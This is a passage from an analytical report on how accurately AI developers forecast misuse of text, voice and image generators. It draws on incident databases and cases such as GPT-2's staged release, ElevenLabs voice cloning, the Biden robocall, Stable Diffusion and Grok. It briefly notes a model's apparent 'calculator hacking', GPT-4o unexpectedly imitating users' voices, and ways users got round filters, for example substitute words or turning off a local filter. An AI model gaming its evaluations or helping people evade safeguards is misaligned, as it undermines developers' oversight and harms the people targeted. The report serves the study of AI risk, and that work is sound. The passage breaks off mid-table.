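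Malicious use was the most common failure recorded, appearing in 198 incidents, about 40%. The next most common were problematic collection or use of data (86), undisclosed or unwelcome use of AI (80), such as replacing a human artist, and hallucination (56), in which a system presents false claims as fact. Only six cases were recorded as "unanticipated use", defined as a developer's failure to anticipate a plausible use of the system.

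Li and colleagues judged from public reports and did not check what developers had written before release, so their count does not show that developers had foreseen the use in the other 493 cases. A news story about a cloned voice in a telephone scam will rarely mention whether the company behind the cloning tool had warned of such scams. The label "malicious use" means only that somebody intended harm, which a developer may or may not have predicted. The figure of six could mean that developers anticipated nearly everything, or that the reports seldom gave the researchers a reason to label a use as unforeseen.

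The types of misuse were familiar, mainly impersonation, scams, political fakes and sexual images made without consent. Developers could easily have named these in advance, though hindsight makes that easy to believe. A count of news stories doesn't show how many incidents of each type developers expected.

The kinds of failure differed strongly by type of output. Of the 499 incidents, 219 involved text, 93 images, 76 video, 49 audio and 62 several kinds of output. Hallucination stood out among the text systems, while malicious use was the leading failure for every other type. This matters for forecasting because a developer can measure false statements by replaying old conversations, as OpenAI does, but replaying requests to an image generator would not show which of its pictures somebody will later use to blackmail a classmate.

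Most of the incidents also harmed people who had not been using the system, such as the subject of a fake video. A company that tests a new version on a small group of users and studies their ratings could easily miss this harm, since the user may be happy with the result. Li and colleagues contrast their findings with Velázquez and colleagues' earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds, in which most harms were not malicious and most fell on the user.

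### Who intended the harm

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, offers another way to sort incidents. Hoffmann works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, and distinguishes six routes from an AI system to harm. Three are intentional:

- Harm by design comes from a system that somebody built to do damage, such as an app for undressing people in photographs.
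- Misuse is harmful use of a system against its developer's intentions.
- Attacks are attempts to break into a system or get around its safeguards.

The other three are unintentional:

- AI failures include errors, malfunctions and biased output.
- Failures of human oversight occur when a person who should catch a mistake doesn't.
- Integration harm comes from a system that works as planned in a setting where it does damage. Starbucks, for example, used scheduling software that matched staffing to expected customers and left workers with erratic hours.

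Hoffmann applied these categories to a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database. AI failures contributed to 89, more than any other mechanism. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' findings because Hoffmann's sample included older and simpler systems, such as facial recognition and driver assistance.

In 48 of the 200 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell misuse from harm by design, because outsiders usually can't see which model an app runs on. Anyone grading a forecast needs to know the difference, because the maker of an undressing app knows what the app is for, while the developer of a general image generator may not have expected users to turn it to that purpose. One incident can also involve both, when an app designed for harm runs on a general model. Every undressing tool that Li and colleagues could identify was built on an openly available model such as Stable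 Diffusion.

Hoffmann also argues that a system's power is a poor guide to the harm it will do, since many incidents involve simple systems built for one task. These examples show that simple systems can cause serious harm, but we can't tell how harm varies with capability without knowing how many simple and powerful systems are in use. Hoffmann's more helpful example is fake pornography. Image generators have existed since about 2017, but incidents surged once undressing apps and pornographic video generators became more widely available online. That supports looking at how many users a release reaches as well as what it can do.

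### How an incident gets into the record

MIT's harm ratings are part of its AI Incident Tracker, which covers 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *How is AI harming us?* The tracker labels 51% of incidents as intentional, and the most common purpose of the systems involved is generating deepfake video. Fraud and manipulation made up a larger share of incidents each year from 2021 to 2025, while the share caused by a lack of capability or robustness fell. Most of the recent incidents involving malicious actors were frauds, scams or targeted attacks. The data include very few cyberattacks.

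These trends describe what journalists and volunteers chose to report. They are more likely to report a fake video of a prime minister than an employee who quietly relies on a chatbot's mistake. Li and colleagues add that companies have little incentive to publish problems they find during development, and that people often hide their use of AI at school or work. The calculator hacking that OpenAI found in GPT-5.4 would probably not appear in an incident database.

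Reporting bias also affects the comparison with researchers' lists. Social, economic and environmental harm made up 18% of researchers' risks and less than 4% of incidents. Rao and colleagues don't conclude that researchers overestimated these risks, because incident records rarely capture harm that builds slowly. A falling share can also mislead, because if reports of fraud grow quickly, the share of incidents due to system failures can shrink even while the number of failures rises.

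Totals depend heavily on what each database counts as an incident. The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that listed about 17,000 "incidents & hazards" by September 2026, more than ten times as many as the MIT tracker. Software compiles that list from news articles, and the entries include a study in which AI agents developed their own shorthand inside a simulation. The AI Incident Database, by contrast, normally requires a specific event in which somebody was harmed or nearly harmed.

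The latest counts by type come from the database's editors. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorted the 148 incidents added to the database between May and July 2026 into ten groups.

| Kind of incident | New records, May to July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 |
| Political and geopolitical influence | 25 |
| False citations and other errors in formal records | 19 |
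| Robotaxis, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
| Sexual images made with AI | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation, including other fake media | 12 |
| Chatbots linked to self-harm, violence or delusions | 11 |
| AI agents, hacking and operational misuse | 11 |
| Public authorities and automated decisions | 8 |
| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 |

Fraud is the largest group here too, but Atherton warns against using the groups' sizes to measure how often each harm occurred. The political group is large partly because Atherton noticed reports of fake election videos in Kosovo and searched the local press for earlier cases. Some new records are of old events, such as an alleged wrongful arrest in 2021. The database had added 108 incidents in the three months to January 2026 and, judging by its numbering, 109 in the next three. The rise to 148 may reflect the editors' research as much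 as any increase in harm.

### Looking for the update behind an incident

None of these counts separates incremental updates from new capabilities. To do that, a record would have to identify the version of the model involved, when the developer released it and what had changed. The AI Incident Database's current rules, which Atherton and McGregor (2026) set out in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, ask editors for these details about each incident:

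- a title, a date and a short description
- the developer and the deployer, meaning whoever put the system to use
- the people or things harmed
- the "implicated systems"
- an optional editor's note

There is no separate field for a version number, a release date or a recent change. The guide defines an "incident variant" as another incident with the same system and similar causes and harms, not as one involving a different version of the model.

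Editors can name a model under "implicated systems" if they know it, which sometimes helps narrow down which update was involved. Of the 11 chatbot incidents in Atherton's roundup, at least seven have titles that mention only ChatGPT, a product that has run on many models. One title names GPT-4o, in connection with a man's delusions in March 2025, but that doesn't identify the update because OpenAI changed GPT-4o repeatedly under the same name. One of those changes produced the flattering version that OpenAI withdrew that April.

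An incident's date could help a researcher work out which version was running, but it is not always exact. If editors can't establish when the event or the harm occurred, they may use the date of a court filing or the first report. Some other collections have recorded only the year, as *Why We Need to Know More* found for two of the three incident databases it compared. A product that changes every few weeks could have had a dozen versions in a year.

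The MIT tracker adds ratings for severity and intent, but it doesn't show whether an incident followed a recent release. According to the AI Incident Database, it classifies the timing of harm only as before deployment, after deployment or other. An incident on the day after an update and one involving a model that has not changed for three years both count as "post-deployment". *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes a common format with new fields for severity, causes and harms. These fields would make incidents easier to compare but wouldn't by themselves show what a developer had just released.

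Recorded incidents often can't be traced to a particular model. Most titles in Atherton's fraud group name the victim or the person impersonated, and describe the image or voice only as "AI-generated" or a deepfake. Without knowing who developed the generator, nobody can look up what that developer predicted.

A product name can also be a poor basis for grouping incidents. Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton (2026), in *Matching Incidents to Use Cases*, call matching by tool or vendor "the least reliable" approach, because incidents involving a popular model come from many unrelated uses. They instead match incidents by what people were using the system for, which suits a hospital or bank that wants to learn from failures elsewhere, whatever the model. But a researcher comparing updates with new capabilities needs to know which model was involved.

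The type of output doesn't reliably show whether harm came from a new capability or an update, because capabilities such as voice cloning and video generation were new only when the public first got them. Users were already making abusive imitations of celebrities with ElevenLabs' voice software in 2023, so a scam with a cloned voice in 2026 could involve the latest of many routine updates. Counting every such case as harm from a new capability would make updates look safer than they are.

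Researchers can still use the databases to find cases, then establish for each one which version was running, what had changed and what the developer had written before release. This is slow and works only where the developer or a court has made enough information public. Hoffmann recommends mandatory incident reporting that would gather detailed information about the system involved. If those reports included the model version, its release date and any recent change in tools or permissions, researchers could directly compare updates with new capabilities, at least for reported incidents.

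## Text generation, from GPT-2 to current misuse reports

Text generation is the oldest case that researchers can trace from forecast to outcome, because OpenAI recorded the harms it feared before releasing GPT-2 in February 2019 and later published its findings. GPT-2 could continue any passage a user gave it, often staying coherent for a page or more. No widely available product did that at the time, so it counts as a new capability class. GPT-3, GPT-4 and their successors wrote better text of the same kind, and researchers can use the record of their misuse to judge how accurate the original forecast remained.

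### What OpenAI feared in 2019

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four malicious uses for a system like GPT-2:

- writing misleading news articles
- impersonating people online
- automating abusive or faked posts on social media
- automating spam and phishing, meaning messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money

OpenAI also allowed for "other applications we can't yet anticipate", which is too vague to count towards recall. It did not rank the four it named, or estimate how often or when they would occur.

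Interviews in Shevlane's dissertation show that OpenAI staff were thinking about politics. A senior member of OpenAI remembered people advising against a release before the November 2018 US midterm elections, and also remembered sitting in an airport generating fake news about Brexit. Another interviewee mentioned misinformation on Facebook around the 2016 and 2018 elections.

Staff also withheld GPT-2 because they expected much more capable models within a few years and wanted AI researchers to get used to holding some work back. That is why the senior member called the decision partly "a symbolic thing". The list was therefore both a forecast and an argument for changing how researchers publish, which makes it hard to tell how much harm OpenAI expected from GPT-2 itself.

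### Four releases in nine months

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Full model withheld over deceptive, biased or abusive text |
| May | 355 million | Riskier than the small model, but many others could already build one like it |
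| August | 774 million | 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for *New York Times* articles |
| November | 1.5 billion | Credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August model |

The credibility figures came from researchers at Cornell University, one of four outside groups that OpenAI let study the larger models early. The August result made OpenAI "generally more cautious", although a person had selected some of the samples that readers saw. In November the gain from doubling the model's size looked small, which made OpenAI more inclined to release the full version. Another partner, a centre for the study of terrorism at the Middlebury Institute, retrained GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, from white supremacy to jihadist Islamism, which showed that extremists could misuse the model but not that any had.

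OpenAI also looked for real misuse. The final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, sorts possible misusers by skill and resources, from amateurs to well-funded state groups. By November, OpenAI had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no code, instructions or actual cases. It reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

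OpenAI reported no strong evidence that GPT-2 had been misused, but its search could hardly have been complete, because anyone could download the released versions and run them without OpenAI's knowledge. Staff had to search the internet for traces. A discreet spammer would have left few, and a government would probably have left none. The finding does make widespread, conspicuous misuse by amateurs unlikely, because they had easy access to the models. A developer named Adam King put the released versions on a public website in May 2019, and OpenAI's final report warned that such easy interfaces could widen misuse.

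OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but judged it too inaccurate to use alone. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 1,000 of them machine-written, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It will flag 950 machine-written posts and 49,950 human ones, so only about 2% of the posts it flags will be machine-written. At 99.9% accuracy, the bottom of the range OpenAI thought a working system would need, half of the flagged posts would be machine-written.

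### The critics, and a grade for GPT-2

Many AI researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. Some argued on social media that GPT-2's output was too unreliable for malicious users, according to Shevlane, and some resented that journalists had tried the model before scientists could. Critics also objected that nobody could build defences against a model they could not study. A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI made that case by building a similar model, Grover, and showing that it was good at detecting fake news it had generated.

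OpenAI had defenders too. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* accepted that people had long been able to fake media with tools such as Photoshop, but argued that doing so had never been so easy. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) set out the case for release, but agreed with OpenAI that judging malicious use takes experts from several fields and a knowledge of their history.

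The complaint about access seems the strongest, because denying researchers access led some of them to replicate GPT-2, which weakened the restriction. The Grover team had asked for the model and received terms too narrow for its research. Two graduate students at Brown University couldn't get GPT-2 to study, so they published their own full-size copy before OpenAI released the original. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose the early testers, partly because testers picked by the developer may fear losing access if they publish unflattering results.

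None of the four listed uses had visibly occurred with GPT-2 after nine months, so on the available evidence the forecast had a precision of zero for that model. All four have occurred with later models, so as a forecast about text generation in general, the same list has a precision of 100%. That figure makes the forecast look better than it was, because a forecast with no date can't be proved wrong by a delay. OpenAI explained that misuse would become more likely as text became more reliable, which is consistent with what happened next.

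OpenAI was only partly prepared for misuse of GPT-2. Delaying the release gave researchers time to test the model, but nothing OpenAI built could stop someone from misusing a copy they had downloaded. No wave of misuse came, so nobody learned whether the delay would have helped against one, and this single case can't show whether staged release works in general.

### GPT-3 and the misuse OpenAI met

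When OpenAI released GPT-3 in June 2020, it kept the model on its own computers and let approved developers send requests through an API. OpenAI could now watch what people did with a text model and cut off their access.

The paper that introduced GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, listed more possible misuses than the GPT-2 announcement. As quoted in DevPath's *Navigating Risks*, the list covered misinformation, spam, phishing, abuse of legal and governmental processes, fraudulent academic essays, and "pretexting" (inventing a story to win someone's trust). In practice, OpenAI prepared mainly for influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion.

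OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that by March 2022 the company had stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. Its two examples are spam promoting dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had not anticipated some of this misuse, and it had anticipated other kinds but not expected them to be so common.

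OpenAI didn't say which example belonged in which group, but the earlier lists help sort them. Both lists include spam, so medical spam counts as misjudged. Racist role-play is better graded as missed, because the closest entry is abusive content for social media, which a user sends to other people. Role-play can stay between the user and the model, and neither list mentions that kind of use.

A clearer failure of foresight came to light in April 2021. Players of *AI Dungeon*, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3, were using it to write sexual stories about children. A member of OpenAI's policy team told Shevlane that the company had been "ahead of the curve" on monitoring political content but was "somewhat surprised" by the sexual stories. OpenAI did catch the misuse through its monitoring, and the game's makers added a filter at the company's request. Players then complained that the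 filter blocked harmless phrases such as "8-year-old laptop".

Shevlane offers two explanations for such gaps. First, analysts tended to ask what harm text can do, which led them to bias, fraud and propaganda. Studying what customers were building would have suggested other risks. Second, developers pay most attention to risks they can do something about. With GPT-2, OpenAI could decide only when to release a bigger model, so it discussed a few broad dangers. Once it could approve or refuse each application of GPT-3, its guidelines began to cover specific uses such as medical diagnosis and sorting tweets by political sentiment. If Shevlane is right, a risk list partly reflects which controls a developer has, so a short list may not mean that staff lacked imagination.

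### A limit on length

OpenAI's best-documented safeguard against propaganda, a maximum length for GPT-3's output, failed because it targeted long articles, which were the wrong form of propaganda to focus on. People had written long misleading articles by hand in earlier influence operations, and OpenAI reasoned that a text generator would let them produce many more.

OpenAI later tested this reasoning by letting a small number of customers generate long texts, and found that the length restrictions had little effect on how often users broke its rules. It came to think that the greater risk might be short posts that amplify misleading content or make it look popular.

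In hindsight, a limit on length could do little, because an advertisement for a fake cure takes two sentences, role-play proceeds in short turns, and anyone who wants a long article can ask for it in pieces. The pilot was still a good way to find this out, because loosening a safeguard for a few customers shows whether it was preventing anything. OpenAI had a safeguard against influence operations at launch, but it did little. The company was less prepared for spam and role-play, since its detection systems were at first built for other risks, and it admitted being slow to act where it had no clear policy.

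All this comes from OpenAI's review of itself. The company chose the examples and didn't say how many violations of any type there were or how many customers were in the pilot. The "hundreds" of misusers could be a large or a tiny share of GPT-3's users. OpenAI said it was exploring ways to share statistics on safety incidents that year, which would have helped show how common misuse was.

The review was also limited to misuse that OpenAI had noticed. In the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, a student at Berkeley, used GPT-3 to write self-help blog posts and passed them off as human work. One reached the top of the forum Hacker News. Porr stopped after two weeks by choice, not because OpenAI intervened. As Porr told Shevlane, the text of such a post doesn't reveal the deception, which lies in where someone publishes it.

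### Fraud after GPT-4

In its GPT-4 system card, published in March 2023, OpenAI warned of influence operations and fraud. It expected the model to be better than GPT-3 at producing realistic, targeted text. Its testing suggested that GPT-4 could rival human propagandists in many areas, especially with a human editor, and that it could help draft phishing e-mails. Like the earlier lists, the card did not include an estimate of how often these misuses would occur.

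Since early 2024 OpenAI has also published regular reports on accounts it bans. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes in detail how a romance scam, probably run from Cambodia, used its models against Indonesian men:

1. The scammers had ChatGPT write advertisements for a fake dating service and aimed them at men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining.
2. The advertisements led to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men on to the messaging app Telegram.
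3. There, staff using ChatGPT and an automated system kept up the romance and pressed each man to complete "tasks" that cost more and more money.
4. The scammers finally invented fees to extract one large payment, which they called the "kill", and blocked the victim.

OpenAI thinks the scam network was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. Most of OpenAI's evidence is what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, including daily reports on each victim, and the company couldn't verify their claims.

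Another group in the same report offered to recover money for people who had already been defrauded. It posed as law firms and as the FBI's internet crime centre, and used ChatGPT to make a fake membership card for the New York State Bar Association. But it most often asked ChatGPT to translate messages to and from its targets.

OpenAI foresaw fraud, and fairly closely the form it took, since its lists of possible misuses included persuasive messages under false identities from the beginning. Nobody forecast the scale of the fraud, so the accuracy of foresight on that point can't be judged. Fraud is inherently hard to block at the level of single requests, because a request to translate a friendly message looks the same whether it comes from a romantic partner or a scammer. OpenAI therefore relied on finding patterns across whole accounts and then banning those accounts, often after people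 had lost money.

### Influence operations and the value of text

People now use language models to produce cheap propaganda, as OpenAI originally feared, but the difficulty of producing text seems to have limited propagandists less than the company assumed. In its February 2026 report, OpenAI said that accounts linked to the Russian network Rybar used ChatGPT to write batches of short comments, which other accounts then posted on X and Telegram. Some posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none. OpenAI concluded that the AI-written content was not the decisive factor in how many views a post got, and that the popularity of the account posting it probably mattered more.

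In October 2026 OpenAI banned accounts belonging to a Russian and an Iranian operation, which it rated 5 and 4 out of 6 for severity. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that they were the first operations OpenAI had described as high-impact. The Iranian group placed almost 100 articles under fake bylines, a use much like one on the 2019 list. But the Russians mainly used the models to write internal reports to a superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). They also forged leaked documents with ChatGPT. However, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that much of what their fake research centre published was original work by people in Latin America who apparently didn't know who employed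 them. A high severity rating therefore describes the operation and is not a good measure of how much the model contributed.

OpenAI foresaw that its models would be used in influence operations but partly misjudged how. It expected them to matter mostly for writing propaganda, but users also wanted them for translation, clerical work and programming. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes Chinese-linked accounts that asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage posts across several platforms.

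Refusals have had mixed results. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and it refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. The wider effort used Chinese models running on its own machines. A grade for one company's preparation would not reflect that the harm apparently happened even though the safeguard worked.

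### Old harms done faster

Most of the evidence suggests that text models have helped people commit familiar harms more quickly. Google's threat analysts reported in January 2025 that state-backed groups were getting more done with its Gemini models but were not yet developing new abilities. OpenAI likewise found in its October 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, that people were adding AI to old methods. It pointed out in February 2026 that scammers were already using letters and telegrams in the nineteenth century. In June 2026, OpenAI identified an apparently "novel tactic", a small variation on using fake supporters in which invented American and Chinese immigrant personas were used to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States.

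Speeding up familiar kinds of harm can still change who is able to carry them out. Anthropic's August 2025 threat report described North Korean workers who fraudulently held programming jobs at foreign companies and depended on its model Claude for both the code and the English. Many could not have kept their jobs without it. Earlier that year, Anthropic had found a commercial influence service using Claude to decide when each of more than 100 fake accounts should like, share or comment. Job fraud and fake supporters already existed, but a forecast that named only the kind of harm would have missed how many more people could now attempt it. The larger change came from giving models tools, which let coding agents carry out intrusions largely by themselves.

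The threat reports are a poor basis for measuring growth in misuse. Each company describes only cases that it detected on its own service and chose to publish, so the number of cases may reflect how much the company investigated rather than how much misuse occurred. OpenAI's accounts of the two Cambodian scams name ChatGPT and the API but no model version, so they cannot show whether a particular update made the fraud easier.

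Misuse reports show that the kinds of misuse have changed little through several generations of better text models. OpenAI's June 2025 report included cases of scams, comment spam, covert influence and deceptive employment. In August 2026, TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* listed romance fraud, fake investments and police impersonation by one Cambodian network. A developer that expected each new release to be misused in the same ways as GPT-3 would have predicted most of these, but it would have had much less idea how many victims to expect.

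## Voice cloning, image generation and video generation

Most of the harms from speech generators fall on people other than the user, as with generative AI in general, according to a study by Hutiri and colleagues that Li and colleagues cite. Developers therefore have to forecast whom users will imitate as well as what they will ask for. With voice and image generators, unlike with text, one company's published warning can sometimes be compared with the harm another company's product caused.

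### Two companies that could clone a voice

OpenAI built Voice Engine, a model that copies a voice from a 15-second recording, in late 2022. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024) describes how the company widened its use in steps. Staff began demonstrating it to policymakers in the summer of 2023. In September ChatGPT began using it for spoken replies, and in November developers got six preset voices, all based on recordings by professional actors. Late that year a few partners began testing custom voices, which copy the voice of a person the customer chooses.

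OpenAI published its forecast in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* on 29 March 2024. It wrote that imitating people's voices had "serious risks", especially in an election year, and urged banks to stop using voices to identify customers. It decided not to release its voice-cloning tool widely. It argued that any wide release should include a check that the original speaker had agreed and a "no-go voice list" that blocks voices too similar to those of prominent people. Its partners had to get the speaker's explicit consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial.

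Doctors at Lifespan, an American health system, had used Voice Engine to give a young patient with a brain tumour her voice back, working from a video she had made for school. Because of the restriction, most people in her position could not get the tool from OpenAI.

ElevenLabs, a start-up founded by former Google and Palantir employees, announced an open beta of its speech software on 23 January 2023. Futurism reports that the company advertised it as the most realistic and versatile speech software ever. Anybody could sign up quickly and clone a voice from about a minute of clean recording. By the following Sunday, Vice found, users of the anonymous forum 4chan were sharing clips in which celebrities appeared to make racist and violent statements. In one, a copy of the actor Emma Watson's voice read from *Mein Kampf*. Vice linked the clips to ElevenLabs partly because a 4chan post that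 collected them also pointed to the beta. The next day, the company said it was seeing "an increasing number of voice cloning misuse cases".

ElevenLabs could already trace any clip to the account that made it, but tracing helps only after a clip has been misused. On 1 February, nine days after announcing the beta, it promised to stop free users from creating custom voices, to release a tool for detecting AI-generated audio and to ban accounts that others reported for harmful content, according to The Verge's *4chan users embrace AI voice clone tool to generate celebrity hatespeech* (2023).

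ElevenLabs does not appear to have published a harm forecast before the beta, so on the public record it missed this harm, though its staff may have foreseen it privately. Its preparation was also weak, because the payment barrier it added within days was simple enough to have been in place at launch.

OpenAI gets a better grade than ElevenLabs, but its foresight is less impressive because its warning and its limits came after the misuse had begun. It published the warning 14 months after the 4chan clips. By then a journalist had used ElevenLabs' software to get into his own bank account with a copy of his own voice, so OpenAI's advice to banks described something that had already happened. The limits OpenAI placed on its 2023 products also came after the clips. OpenAI clearly foresaw what would happen if it released Voice Engine, and it was prepared, since almost nobody could misuse the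 tool. It is impossible to tell whether it would have been as cautious without a competitor's example. Its caution also did not keep voice cloning from the public, who could get it elsewhere.

### The New Hampshire robocall

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters got an automated phone call that imitated President Biden's voice. The call told them not to vote, according to the FCC (2024), the American communications regulator. It used one of Biden's catchphrases, "What a bunch of malarkey". New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reports that Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, was accused of hiring a magician to make the recording.

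GZERO Media reports that the recording was made with ElevenLabs' software. The company banned the account responsible, and in February it changed its policy on impersonating public figures. By then it had known for a year that users liked to imitate famous people, so it almost certainly foresaw this kind of harm, but it didn't prepare well enough. A block on the voices of leading candidates, like the list OpenAI proposed two months later, might have prevented the recording.

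Still, the developer could not see some of the harm. Kramer's campaign also faked the number that appeared on voters' phones, and a company that generates audio does not see how somebody later delivers it. The FCC penalized the caller and the carrier. It fined Kramer $6 million, and WBUR (2024) reports that the carrier, Lingo Telecom, agreed to pay $1 million. In February the FCC had also confirmed that existing law bans cloned voices in robocalls.

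We don't know how many people stayed at home because of the call. Kramer denied suppressing turnout and pointed out that Biden won easily as a write-in candidate (Fortune, 2024), but the winning margin doesn't show how many supporters the call deterred from voting.

### When the model copied its user

Voice generation also reached ChatGPT as an update to an existing product. Users could already talk to the chatbot, but GPT-4o produced speech directly instead of passing its text to a separate voice model. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) forecast that generated voices could increase fraud through impersonation and help spread false information, and called these risks very similar to those of Voice Engine.

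The card also describes a harm that involves no malicious user. On rare occasions in testing, GPT-4o unexpectedly imitated the user's voice. OpenAI trained the model on a few approved voices and added a classifier that stops the model mid-speech if the voice changes. In OpenAI's own tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and 96% of its alarms in English were correct. As with the GPT-2 detector, the 96% figure would probably be much lower in ordinary use, where real cases are rare. OpenAI judged the remaining risk "minimal".

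This harm counts as foreseen, and safeguards were in place at launch. It was easier to foresee than the robocall because the fault was in the model, so staff could discover it by using the model extensively, without guessing what a stranger might want to do with it. OpenAI dealt with deliberate fraud more bluntly, by not letting users upload a recording for the model to imitate.

### Custom voices and fraud by 2026

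OpenAI has since widened access to voice cloning for companies that want a voice of their own. Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*, announced the change along with improvements that made copies more faithful to the sample. OpenAI's current instructions still restrict cloning from recordings to eligible customers. Each customer must supply the sample to be copied and a recording of the speaker reading a fixed sentence of consent, and the two voices must match. An organisation can create at most 20 such voices.

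The consent recording closely resembles the check that OpenAI called for in March 2024, so a forecast led to a specific safeguard. A fraudster might get around it by producing the consent sentence with another company's cloning tool. OpenAI also lets every API customer create a voice from a written description, and relies on a rule against asking for a named person's voice. Its competitor xAI lets customers clone a voice from a clip of up to two minutes, though only enterprise customers can do so through its API.

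The best available figures on fraud come from the FBI's complaints centre. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) reports 22,364 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of $893 million. That is about 4% of the $20.9 billion in reported losses from all cybercrime. Scammers often target people over 60 or so with calls that use a relative's cloned voice to beg for money. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, puts older adults' share of the AI losses at $352 million.

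None of these totals is for voice cloning alone. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* attributes $632 million of the losses to investment scams, and more than $30 million to business fraud that used AI-written e-mails or cloned voices. The true totals could be higher, because victims may never learn that a voice was cloned. The reported totals could also include cases in which AI made little difference. OpenAI named this kind of fraud in advance but gave no figure to compare with the $893 million, and the complaints don't show whose software the criminals used.

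### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion

In 2022, two image generators became available to the public within months of each other, one in stages and the other all at once. Both could produce pictures from written descriptions much better than any earlier widely available product.

OpenAI's system card for DALL-E 2, from April 2022, covered sexual and violent pictures, bias, disinformation and harassment. Its examples of harassment were unusually specific: editing a photograph to remove a religious garment, put meat on a vegetarian's plate, or show a married person holding hands with a stranger. A filter for nudity or blood would miss all three. The card also described users getting around word filters with substitutes, such as "red liquid" for "blood".

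OpenAI began with a few hundred users, many of them staff or people staff knew. In May it reported that users had made three million images, and that its systems had flagged about 0.05% of those that users downloaded or shared. Reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flags, or roughly 15 violations per 100,000 such images. In July it began inviting a million people from its waiting list, but refused uploads with realistic faces. It allowed those uploads in September, after improving its filters, and removed the waiting list later that month.

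OpenAI foresaw the harms and had working safeguards against them. But the low violation rate is weak evidence of how the general public would behave, because the first users were hand-picked and knew that OpenAI was watching.

Stability AI and its academic partners released Stable Diffusion in August 2022 as a file that anybody could download. The model card listed misuses that overlap heavily with those on OpenAI's list: impersonating people without their consent, spreading disinformation and showing sexual content to people who had not agreed to see it. The software included a filter for sexual images, but users running it at home could turn the filter off by changing a line or so of code, and Stability AI could not recall the copies people had downloaded.

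The most serious consequences took about a year to become clear. In October 2023 the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse material online, reported finding 20,254 AI-generated images on a single dark-web forum in one month. Its analysts examined the 11,108 they thought most likely to be criminal and confirmed that 2,978 were. The charity pointed out that offenders could legally download everything they needed and work offline, where nobody could detect them. That description fits Stable Diffusion but not DALL-E 2, although the charity could not trace every image to a particular model.

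Stable Diffusion's developers named sexual misuse but not its worst form or its scale, so this case counts as misjudged. They were also much less prepared than OpenAI. The two developers listed very similar harms, so foresight explains little of the difference in outcomes. OpenAI kept its model on its own computers, where it could refuse requests, close accounts and change the rules every few weeks.

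### ChatGPT's image generator

On 25 March 2025 OpenAI added GPT-4o's image generator to ChatGPT, which brought realistic photo editing to an existing product. In an addendum to the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI acknowledged that, without safeguards, the tool could alter photographs in ways that harmed the people in them. At launch OpenAI blocked realistic edits of photographs of children, refused requests for images in the style of a living artist, and let adult public figures opt out of being depicted.

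OpenAI was much less ready for the number of users. By its own count, more than 130 million people made over 700 million images in about a week, and it had to limit use because it was running short of computing power. Many users were turning family photographs into scenes in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. OpenAI's rule protected the styles of individual living artists but allowed those of studios, even though Ghibli's best-known director was alive. People disagree about whether copying a style is harmful. If it is, OpenAI had identified this kind of harm but made its rule too narrow.

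Within days people were also posting convincing fake receipts. AppZen, which sells software for checking expense claims, told the *Financial Times* in October 2025 that AI-made receipts accounted for about 14% of the fraudulent documents it had caught in September, compared with none a year earlier. AppZen benefits if the problem looks large, and its figure covers every image generator. Still, the figure suggests that OpenAI misjudged what form deception would take. It had warned about deceptive pictures since DALL-E 2, but mainly with propaganda in mind rather than everyday fraud such as inflated expense claims.

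### Grok and photographs of real people

The best-documented failure among image tools involves xAI's chatbot Grok, because a regulator obtained the developer's own assessment. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026) describes how Grok gained the ability to edit photographs through a series of changes, none of which alone looks like the launch of an undressing tool.

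| Date | Change to Grok |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | Users of X can generate images, with another company's model |
| December 2024 | xAI switches to its own model, Aurora, on X and in Grok's separate app and website |
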